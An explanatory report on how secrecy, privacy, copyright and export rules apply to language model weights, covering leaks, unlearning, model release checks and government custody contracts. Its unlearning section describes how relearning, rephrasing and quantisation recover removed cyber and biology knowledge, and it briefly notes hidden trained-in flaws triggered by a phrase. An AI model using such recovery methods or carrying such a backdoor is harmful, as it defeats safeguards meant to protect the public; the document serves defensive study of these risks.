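A model trained only on unclassified data, such as the commercial satellite images the Pentagon planned to use first, may still be classified. Under the rule on compilation, a collection of unclassified items can be classified if together they reveal a relationship that no single item reveals and whose disclosure would harm national security. For example, thousands of public photographs, job advertisements and shipping records might show where a navy repairs its submarines. Organisations often fine-tune models to find links of this kind.

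Staff can classify the collection derivatively if existing guidance covers the link between the items. If the link is new, the eCFR rules require staff to refer it to an original classification authority, an official with the power to decide that information is secret. That official must be able to describe the expected damage in writing if someone challenges the decision. The agency must also explain under what circumstances the separate items become classified together.

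This procedure works for a map or a table, where an official can see the link. A model may have learned a link that nobody notices until an analyst asks the right question, and the rules do not provide for classifying a model just because it might have learned one. However, a government employee or contractor who creates information and believes it needs classification must protect it while an official decides. An agency could therefore restrict access to a new model until it has tested the model for the most sensitive links.

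The compilation rule covers items that are individually unclassified. If two Secret reports together revealed a fact that needed Top Secret protection, the model would still be classified as Secret under the rule on levels alone. An original classification authority would have to classify the new fact separately.

### Nuclear information

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, without any decision by an official, even if a private citizen works it out. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category.

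A model could therefore produce Restricted Data without having trained on any. If it used public physics to work out a new detail of a weapon's design, that detail could be classified as soon as the model produced it. In 1979 the government relied on this doctrine to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had based on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court decided how far the doctrine extends.

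Under the regulations for other classified information, agencies should avoid mixing it with Restricted Data in one document where practicable. A mixed document cannot be automatically declassified until the Department of Energy removes the nuclear designation. If these rules apply to weights, one report containing Restricted Data in a training set would block automatic declassification of the whole model. An agency would do better to leave such reports out of general training sets or confine them to a separate adapter.

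### When a model contains personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) at Ireland's request. It concluded that trained models are not always anonymous, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if its developer never meant the model to reveal it.

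Under the EDPB's test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user was looking for it.

Regulators must consider all the means that the organisation responsible for the data, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. The hospital models that Li and colleagues trained would probably fail this test because they reproduced passages from patients' records. Even an inaccurate answer can be personal data if it relates to an identifiable person.

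Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relationships between them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) agrees that models usually contain no separate records but asks whether someone could still recover personal data from them. Experiments in extracting training data from models support the EDPB's approach.

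Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one, because fewer people could attack it. But they should also consider direct access to the weights and accidental disclosure. For example, a filter that blocks patients' names in a chatbot's answers makes a leak through queries less likely, but it doesn't protect against someone who has copied the weights.

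An organisation that claims its model is anonymous needs evidence, such as records of how it filtered the data, whether it used differential privacy, how much training data it had relative to the number of weights, and which attacks it tested the model against. The EDPB warns that passing tests against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. If the records do not support the claim, a regulator can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle.

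If the weights retain personal data, anyone who receives the model should check whether the developer processed that data lawfully. If the developer broke the law in training but then made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation as long as no personal data is involved, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation.

The opinion does not analyse the GDPR's stricter rules for health data, but it cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on collections that mix sensitive and ordinary data. Under that ruling, if an organisation cannot separate the two when it collects them, one sensitive item brings the whole collection under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. This resembles the American rule that one Top Secret paragraph makes the whole document Top Secret.

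In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The case did not involve AI, but the reasoning could extend to weights. A hospital might recognise a patient from a fragment of a record when an outside company could not, so the same weights might be personal data for the hospital but not for the company.

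The GDPR does not apply to national security activities, so it would govern a hospital's model but generally not an intelligence agency's. In the United States, hospitals come under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which protects identifiable health information in any form or medium. A hospital can treat data as de-identified if it removes 18 listed types of identifier, or if an expert finds that the risk of identification is very small. The first method suits patients' notes, but nobody can find and delete a name in a weights file, so an expert's assessment is the more realistic option for a trained model.

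### Copies in copyright law

Copyright is a minor issue for most American secrets, because reports by federal employees have no copyright in the United States. But courts in copyright cases have had to decide whether weights contain a copy of their training text, and classification officials face a similar question.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that the models contained copies of the lyrics. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" and that users needed no deceptive prompts to obtain them. It considered the technical details of memorisation irrelevant.

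EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The Munich Regional Court accepted that this exception covered the preparation of training data but not the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction and undermined the exception by treating incidental memorisation as infringement. The objection is a serious one for copyright policy but matters less to a custodian, because a secret that a model memorised by accident does as much harm when it leaks. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the dispute as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

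A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the finished model, Stable Diffusion, was an illegal import. To succeed, Getty had to show that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy". Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, reports that the court accepted that an article can be intangible. But in a passage quoted by IRIS Merlin, a European legal database, the judge held that the weights neither were nor stored an infringing copy. She described them as purely the product of patterns learned in training.

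The courts differed partly because they had different evidence. The Munich court had seen ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's images. Her description would not fit every model, since the patterns in Llama 3.1 70B preserved almost all of a Harry Potter novel.

Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve the making of an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025), so it could win without showing that the weights contain its images. The appeal went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

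*Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian dispute over news articles, is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. An Advocate General gives the court a non-binding opinion before it rules. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considers that training a language model on protected works involves reproducing them. But he advises the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggests that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. He also warns that some of his views on such hypothetical points are provisional.

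Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, think that under current law US courts will most likely find a copy of a work in the weights only if the work is easy to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy. The rule would be even worse for secrets, because a foreign intelligence service might spend months extracting one agent's name.

### Export control

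Governments can restrict the export of weights either because a model is very capable or because it contains sensitive technical information. The United States briefly took the first approach. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that added unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to its list of controlled items, under entry ECCN 4E091. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

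This threshold was based on computing power, not the content of the training data, so a small model fine-tuned on missile designs would have fallen below it, while a very large model trained only on public web pages could have exceeded it.

The department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Weights can still be subject to export control, because the department can require a licence for a particular item by notifying the company concerned. In 2026, a dispute about export control cut parts of the National Security Agency off from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

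Older rules on technical information also remain in force. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control "technical data", including information required to design, produce, operate or repair weapons and other military equipment. Classified information about such equipment also counts, so a military model could come under both classification and export rules. The ITAR exclude public information and general scientific principles. The Commerce Department has similar rules for technology with both civilian and military uses.

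If a model can reproduce the specifications of a missile's guidance system, its weights in effect contain technical data, and a company should treat the file as such. The case for this is weaker if the model has learned only general engineering from the same documents. As with classification, the definition of technical data does not specify how reliably a model must reproduce controlled information before the whole file qualifies.

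An export can also occur without the file leaving the country, because the ITAR treat the release of technical data to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. If a French engineer working in Texas asks a model about a missile and receives a controlled specification, the company has probably exported it. The State Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Giving the engineer a login would therefore not be an export in itself, but even one answer containing controlled data could be.

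The ITAR do not treat sending or storing unclassified technical data abroad as an export if the data is end-to-end encrypted and the company meets other conditions, including limits on the countries involved. A company could use this exemption to keep an encrypted backup of its weights in an allied country. To run the model there, it would normally have to decrypt the weights, and would then probably need a licence.

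## How a weights file differs from a controlled document

If secrecy rules apply to a weights file, its custodian has to treat it much like a secret report, recording each copy, marking it, controlling who reads it, and eventually redacting, releasing or destroying it. Security officers developed these steps for paper. Some need only small changes to work for weights, but others depend on someone being able to read the file.

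### Numbering and copying

An older edition of the US industrial security manual, reproduced by The Black Vault, required each Top Secret item to have a copy number, which appeared on the document and on the records of its movements. Every transfer needed a receipt, even within the same company, and staff took inventory once a year. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also required agencies to limit copying to the minimum their operations needed and to leave it to authorised people who knew the procedures.

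A custodian can keep a similar register for weights. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, will confirm that nobody has altered the file. But exact copies all have the same hash, so it cannot show which copy has leaked. To trace a leak, the custodian has to make each copy slightly different, for example by adding a unique watermark.

Limiting the number of copies is harder for a weights file than for a controlled document. Running a model copies its weights from storage into the memory of one or more processors, training software saves them at intervals, and a data centre usually keeps backups. Because copies in memory are constantly created and erased, it makes more sense to register the machines that may hold the weights than to register each copy.

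An inventory can reveal that a paper document was stolen, but not that a file was copied, because the original stays in place. The eCFR requires agencies to store classified information under conditions "designed to deter and detect unauthorized access". For weights, detection means monitoring machines and networks, and there may be little time to react. A 140-gigabyte model is 1,120 gigabits, so sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes at least 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

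| File | Size | Shortest time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 70 billion weights, two bytes each | 140 GB | 18 min 40 s |
| The same model compressed to four bits per weight | 35 GB | 4 min 40 s |
| Adapter with 42 million weights, two bytes each | 84 MB | 0.7 s |
| Ten thousand 500-word reports in plain text | 30 MB | 0.2 s |

The reports are faster to copy than any of the models. A full model's size helps its custodian slightly, because 140 gigabytes leaving a network is easier to notice and block than 30 megabytes. An adapter is too small to provide this advantage.

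### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who requested access and accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta said it would approve requests case by case, according to CyberScoop. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan about a week later. Futurism's *Loose Lips* describes someone with early access as the most likely source.

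Users soon put copies on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. But the original link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central copy to remove. By vetting its users, Meta had limited how many people could leak the model, but it could not recall the model once it leaked.

In January 2024 an unknown model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The employee had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model based on Meta's Llama 2. A watermark can help an owner trace a leak, but it does not stop anyone from running the file. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from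 Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, early users found that Miqu matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most tests.

The Miqu leak came from a customer who had legitimate access to the file, and the LLaMA leak probably also came from someone with legitimate access. Mistral and Meta could tolerate the loss, but an intelligence agency might not be able to. A custodian can remove the risk of a partner leaking the file by giving partners query access instead.

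### Marking and supervised reading

A weights file has no paragraphs to mark as restricted, and nobody can judge its contents by reading it. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues point out in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that a model may have millions of parameters in a binary file, far too many to check by hand. The custodian therefore has to work from a list of the training documents, which shows what the weights could contain but not which parts the model memorised.

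Query access to a model resembles supervised reading of a document. A visitor to a secure reading room can read a document but can't take it away, and a person with query access can use a model without holding the file. Software can also log every question and answer, which is more than a guard in a reading room could do. However, an official can't approve a model's answers beforehand, as they could the pages of a document, because the model generates a new answer to each question.

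### Redaction and machine unlearning

An official can black out a name in a report and release the rest. The nearest equivalent for weights is machine unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the effect of chosen records. Ideally, it would produce the same model as training without those records.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of ordinary training. Each weight *w* becomes *w* + η · ∂L/∂*w*, where η is the learning rate and L is the loss on the unwanted records, so the model gets worse at predicting them. This soon damages the model's performance on other text, so researchers usually combine it with ordinary training on text the model should still handle well. Another common method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's activations on the unwanted text in a random direction.

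Both methods can hide information without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used unlearning on a set of facts, then fine-tuned the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. The tested facts could not be guessed from the ones used for fine-tuning, so the weights must still have contained them. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, restored almost all of the original performance by training on unrelated data. In some cases, rephrasing the questions or adding five examples to the prompt raised accuracy more than tenfold.

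Compression can also restore knowledge that unlearning has hidden. Operators often compress a model by quantising it, which means rounding each weight to one of a small number of values to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that unlearned models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average before compression, and 83% after compression to four bits per weight.

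This happens because unlearning changes each weight very little. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, unlearning typically changes each weight by about 0.000001, while neighbouring four-bit values are about 0.00084 apart. If the weights are spread evenly between those values, only about one in 840 will round differently after unlearning. In the experiments in *QUAIL* (2026), more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value as before. The compressed model is then almost identical to a compressed copy of the original, including its secrets. An agency short of hardware could therefore bring back a secret by accident when it compresses a model to run on fewer chips.

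### Better unlearning since 2025

Newer methods resist these attacks much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, traced the return of knowledge after further training to the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it calculates for each token. These vary mostly along a few directions that many passages share. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes those directions, and an attacker who trains the model on related text changes them back. Xiao and colleagues estimate the share of the change that an attacker reverses along a given direction as

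recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. If the variance is 100 times smaller, the attacker needs 100 times as many steps for the same recovery. Xiao and colleagues therefore made unlearning act on the directions with little variance.

Xiao and colleagues tested a Llama model on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, where random guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 57.6%. The unlearning method RMU cut this to 28.7%, but relearning raised it back to 54.6%. When they added their technique to two earlier ones, the score after relearning was 31.6%, compared with 37.2% for the earlier two alone.

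*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a similar improvement for questions on dangerous biology. Three epochs of relearning raised accuracy from 26% to 51% after ordinary unlearning, but left it at 26% with the new method. When the attacker used 60 relearning samples, accuracy reached 36% with the new method and 63% without it.

Other methods aim to survive compression. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the model and do the unlearning in an adapter, so that the changes are large enough to survive rounding. The custodian must merge this adapter into the model before sharing it, because anyone who can remove the adapter recovers the original model. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a model's score for word-for-word recall of news articles rose only from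 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100 after four-bit compression. Its score for knowledge of the same articles rose more, from 19.4 to 28.8, so compression might still restore a secret that does not depend on exact wording.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an approach that needs more compute. They first trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it further to give almost exactly the same outputs as a model that had never seen Korean. It still relearned Korean much faster than the other model did, so even nearly identical outputs did not prove that the knowledge was gone. They then used distillation, in which a new model with random weights learns to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. In some tests, the new model relearned the removed skill almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. A variant that needs less compute adds random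 noise to the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, it was as robust as a model retrained on filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute that retraining required.

Most of these experiments measured the removal of a whole subject or skill. A custodian may need to be sure that a single name is gone, which a low average score does not show. Unlearning also requires a list of what to remove, so it does not help with secrets that nobody knows the model has learned.

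Retraining is a simpler solution than unlearning for fine-tuned models. The restricted data entered only during fine-tuning, so the custodian can delete the adapter, remove the record from the training set and train a new adapter on the untouched base model. The result is a model that was never trained on the record, which is what unlearning tries to approximate. The custodian has to keep and guard the rest of the training set for as long as the model is in use. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning may work better on facts learned in fine-tuning than on those learned in the original training, but retraining gives more certainty that the record is gone.

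### Models with removable parts

A developer who expects to remove knowledge from a model later can plan for it before training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small share of a model's weights for one subject. Text labelled as about that subject could update only those weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. They used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the model's original performance on biology, compared with 13 million after RMU.

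The 92 million figure was the same as for a model trained without articles on biology and several neighbouring subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that leaving dangerous text out of training gave much better protection than removing it from the model afterwards, and that the gap grew with the size of the model. The advantage of reserved weights is that they tolerate labelling mistakes. When Shilov and colleagues reserved weights for Spanish in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights, so deleting them also removed much of that text's effect.

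*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest counterpart to withholding part of a document. Each data owner takes the same public model, freezes it and trains an extra module on its own data. The finished model combines all the modules and uses a router to select which ones process each token. To exclude one owner's data, an operator removes that owner's module and the matching entry in the router. The removal is complete because no other part of the model was trained on that data.

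With seven such modules, the model performed 41% better on average than the public model alone. On some tests, combining modules helped even though no single module did, which matters to an agency that wants to connect information from different compartments. An agency could train one module per compartment and leave out those a user is not allowed to access. But it can only withhold whole modules. If one report becomes too sensitive to share with everyone who has access to its compartment, the agency has to retrain that module.

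### Destruction

Under the eCFR rules, agencies destroy classified material with approved equipment, and a custodian can do the same with drives that have held weights. Encryption gives weights an advantage over paper because, if every stored copy is encrypted with the same key, destroying the key makes them all useless, including forgotten backups. Destroying the key does not affect a copy that someone has already decrypted, and a contractor's certificate of deletion covers only the copies the contractor knows about.

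Destroying the original also leaves behind any models made from it. Miqu was a retrained version of Llama 2, and the new models in Lee and colleagues' experiments learned only from another model's outputs. If a team trained a smaller model on a secret model's answers, the smaller model could still contain secrets after the custodian deleted the original. Documents have the same problem because people quote and summarise them, which is why classified documents list their sources. A custodian of weights needs a similar register of all models merged, fine-tuned or distilled from the original.

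### Release from secure research environments

Officials can decide whether to declassify a report by reading it. Health research has some of the most detailed procedures for releasing trained models. Approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure systems called trusted research environments, and staff check all results before they leave. In a table of statistics, staff look for entries that could identify someone, such as a cell that describes only one patient. Ritchie and colleagues explain why this check does not work for models. Staff cannot read a model file, which may contain training records in plain form, and a dishonest researcher could hide others among the weights.

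Some common types of model always store records from their training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, sorts each new case by comparing it with those records. *Instance based attacks*, a worked example for staff and researchers, warns that the records leave the environment with the model.

A British project called GRAIMATTER published recommendations for these environments in 2022. Staff should keep some of the data back from the researchers, and when the researchers ask to release a model, they should:

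1. run the model on the reserved data to confirm that it performs as the researchers described;
2. check the file type and make sure that the file is much smaller than the training data;
3. read the training code for signs that someone has hidden data in the model;
4. simulate attacks on the model, without relying only on average results.

If the risk is too high, the researchers can retrain the model with better protection, such as differential privacy, or let outsiders query the model through a secure web service without giving them the file.

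The free software described by Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, automates many of these checks. The software, SACRO-ML, warns researchers before training if their settings are likely to make a model memorise records. After training it attacks the model, including under conditions that are deliberately generous to the attacker. In one test, the attacker has a person's record with one value missing, such as a diagnosis, and tries every possibility to see which makes the model most confident. The software then calculates

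risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly ÷ share of other records guessed correctly

A ratio above 1 means that the model reveals more about the people in its training data than general patterns can explain.

HIC Services, which runs one of these environments, has a technical expert attack each model before release and bases its decision on the worst case. The latest guidance, *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 28 recommendations and assigns each to a role, such as researcher or output checker. It also sorts projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the harm a leak could do.

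These procedures are mostly for models that make predictions from structured records, and language models would need some different tests. An 84-megabyte adapter trained on 30 megabytes of reports would fail the size check even if it had memorised nothing. The missing-value test is easier to adapt because it works much like ranking an agent's real name against invented ones.

Simulated attacks cover only the methods known at the time, and nobody can take back a model after release. An official who declassifies a report knows every sentence the public will read, but one who releases weights can't know everything people will later learn to extract from them. Unless training with differential privacy limited that risk, the safest course is to release a model only when all its restricted sources could be released too.

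### The case that weights differ only in degree

Most classified documents today are digital files, which are as easy to copy as weights. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks. The government could not recall them any more than Meta could recall LLaMA. A custodian can protect weights from copying with much the same controls as a secret database.

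*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that releasing a model reveals less than releasing its training data, because an outsider has to attack the model to learn anything about the data. The argument holds for most records, since researchers have managed to extract few of them.

The damage from stolen weights is much harder to assess than the damage from stolen documents. After a theft of documents, an agency can read its own copies and warn the agents they name. It cannot get a list of names by reading weights, and although it can test whether the model reveals particular names, a patient attacker may find more than the tests did. To be safe, the agency would have to treat every source in the training set as exposed, including sources from compartments that no single employee could have opened.

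An agency can also share an archive more selectively than a model. It can give an ally one report and withhold another, but it can only share or withhold a model as a whole, unless it separated the subjects into removable modules before training.

A model is also a tool. Miqu's users could use it for their own tasks immediately. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model trained on American intelligence reports could analyse its own material with the model, even if it never extracted any secrets. In this respect, the theft is more like losing military equipment than losing a document. An agency may therefore have good reason to guard a model even after declassifying all its training data.

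## Weights held by the government

An agency can get custody of a model by training its own, downloading one with published weights, or licensing a copy of a closed model. Few agencies can afford to train a leading model from scratch. An agency that starts from a downloaded or licensed copy can fine-tune it on its own machines, so neither the restricted data nor the fine-tuned weights have to leave its control.

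### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear weapons and checks that ageing ones would still work. In January 2025 it agreed with OpenAI to install one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's newest supercomputer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), scientists from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model.

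Keating's Vox feature *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes how OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to the laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. At that stage the guards were protecting OpenAI's secrets, because the weights were valuable and unpublished but contained no laboratory data.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3 on a classified network for work such as studying how plutonium ages. The network is not connected to the internet. Scientists type questions at their desktop computers, much as they would with the public version of ChatGPT.

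Published accounts show that scientists query o3, but not that anyone has fine-tuned it on laboratory data. Vox reports that o3 has access to highly sensitive weapons data, and that records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests now serve as training data for AI. Vox does not name the models trained on those records, which could be smaller ones built for simulations.

If the laboratory only uses o3 to read the records, the weights stay as OpenAI delivered them, and the laboratory could delete them without losing or exposing any test data. If the laboratory had trained o3 on the records, the weights could contain nuclear Restricted Data, and OpenAI could not simply take them back.

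Even at Los Alamos, a private company, Triad National Security, does much of the custodian's work, because it manages the laboratory under contract for the Department of Energy. Government custody in this case means that the government controls the site and the machines through a contractor, and the developer has no remote connection to the model.

### Running a model without its vendor

Government custody of model weights requires a lot of hardware. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, has 2,560 chips that each combine a CPU with a GPU, plus 920 other chips. Such a machine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Vox reports that supercomputers at Los Alamos now last three to five years, down from five or six.

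A classified machine can't serve unclassified users. When Los Alamos moved Venado to the secure network, several scientific projects lost access to it. This was a major reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work.

The agency also needs cleared engineers. The vendor of a commercial service can fix faults remotely, but on an isolated network someone with the right clearance has to be on site to install software, find out why answers have become slow or wrong, and restore the model after a failure.

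Updates are a bigger problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, so the laboratory's model was already a generation behind. Each new version needs a new delivery, licence and round of testing.

A fine-tuned model is harder still to replace. Fine-tuning produces a correction, Δ*W*, that fits one particular set of base weights, *W*. The agency cannot add the old correction to a new base model and expect it to work, and if the new model's tables have different dimensions, the addition is impossible. The agency would instead need to:

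1. obtain the new base weights and check their hash against one the vendor supplied separately;
2. fine-tune the new model on the original restricted data, after removing any records that it may no longer use;
3. test the result for accuracy, unsafe behaviour and memorised secrets;
4. move users to the new model and destroy the old one, or keep it under the same protection.

The vendor's test results are of limited use in the third step because they describe the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the new data is harmless. The agency therefore needs its own evaluators, who must have clearance to see the data the model might reveal.

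### Open-weight models

Using an open-weight model is the simplest way for a government agency to hold the weights itself. The agency downloads the file, checks it, moves it to an isolated network and fine-tunes it there. No vendor has to deliver anything or learn what the agency does with the model. OpenAI published two such models, the gpt-oss family, in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone modify them and use them commercially.

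Licences for open-weight models can restrict their use. Meta's terms for Llama ruled out military uses until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. But a developer that has published its weights can enforce such terms only in court, and it is unlikely to find out what happens on a classified network.

The main disadvantage of a published base model for secrecy is that a thief can get it too, which makes the fine-tuned file easier to attack. If the base model were unpublished, the thief would normally have to steal both.

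A model's origin also matters because nobody can read a weights file to check whether the developer trained in a hidden flaw, such as bad advice in response to a certain phrase. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, adds that fine-tuning and distillation often obscure which earlier models a new one came from. It concludes that agencies should accept foreign open-weight models as long as the systems around them are secure. An isolated network stops a model from sending secrets to its developer, but an intelligence agency also has to trust the model's answers, and an isolated model can still give wrong ones.

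### The GSA contract clause

For closed models, custody depends on the contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government can use, spent most of 2026 drafting a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001. The clause covers purchases through GSA, so the Pentagon's own contracts do not automatically include it. But it is the most detailed public attempt to decide who owns a model that a vendor has fine-tuned for the government.

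GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in the draft that companies received in March, lets the vendor keep ownership of the base model and gives the government ownership of all "Custom Developments". These include changes to models "as a result of model training or fine-tuning" if the vendor makes them specifically for the government under the contract. The vendor must reserve these models for the government's exclusive use and treat them as confidential.

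Unless the government orders otherwise, when the contract ends the vendor must delete the government's data and the Custom Developments, including copies, backups and derivatives, and certify the deletion in writing. The government's licence to use the vendor's system ends with the contract.

The draft bans vendors from using government data to train or fine-tune models, which seems odd because it also decides who owns fine-tuned models. The Business Software Alliance objects that the ban could prevent a vendor from customising a model for the agency paying for it. Other parts of the draft permit whatever the contract specifically requires or the contracting officer authorises in writing. An agency that wants a fine-tuned model should therefore name fine-tuning as a task in the contract.

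GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, compare the two versions:

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI systems | Large language models, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses |
| Models customised for the government | Government owns them | Government owns them |
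| Base model | Vendor owns it | Vendor owns it |
| Government's right to use the system | Any lawful government purpose, until the contract ends | Only the work defined in the contract or order, until it ends |
| Disclosure of weights | No specific rule | Vendor need not disclose proprietary weights |
| End of the contract | Deletion with written certificate | Deletion with written certificate |

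Vendors liked the clearer protection for their existing property. ACT (2026), which represents software developers, welcomed confirmation that companies keep their rights in weights they develop before a government contract or independently of one. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also approved of the protection but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. The June draft required contractors to pass many of their obligations on to the model's developer, but a developer that has only published its weights may have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

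GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule. At the end of September GSA issued a final text as a "class deviation", a policy that agencies can use before formal rulemaking is complete. The text took effect on 19 October.

Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that obligations now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this in its comments: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The change removes most of the difficulty for open-weight models, because the developer of a downloaded model never sees the agency's data.

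The final text still treats open-weight models less favourably than fully open ones. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, a model counts as fully open only if its developer publishes the training code and datasets as well as the weights. Contractors need not pass the rules on foreign ownership and control down to suppliers of fully open models, but this exemption does not cover models released as weights alone.

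Will's list of the main revisions includes no change to the ownership of fine-tuned models. GSA did not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison with the June draft. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

### One file with two owners

The drafts divide ownership clearly, but the division is hard to apply to a fully fine-tuned model. Under them, the government owns the customised model and the vendor owns the base weights, *W*. The file contains only the sum *W* + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* is the change made by fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little, anyone who receives the file gets something very close to the vendor's base model.

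A vendor could therefore refuse to hand over the file, arguing that the June draft lets it keep its proprietary weights secret. The agency could reply that it owns the customised model and that the exemption covers only the vendor's own property. Both readings are reasonable. The March draft does not resolve the dispute, because it requires tools for exporting data, conversations and documents but does not expressly require delivery of weights.

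Someone who holds both the original weights *W* and the fine-tuned weights can subtract one from the other to recover the change, Δ*W*, apart from rounding errors. An agency that received only Δ*W*, the part it paid for, would have a large file it could not run without *W*. An adapter avoids some of this trouble because it stores the change separately from the start.

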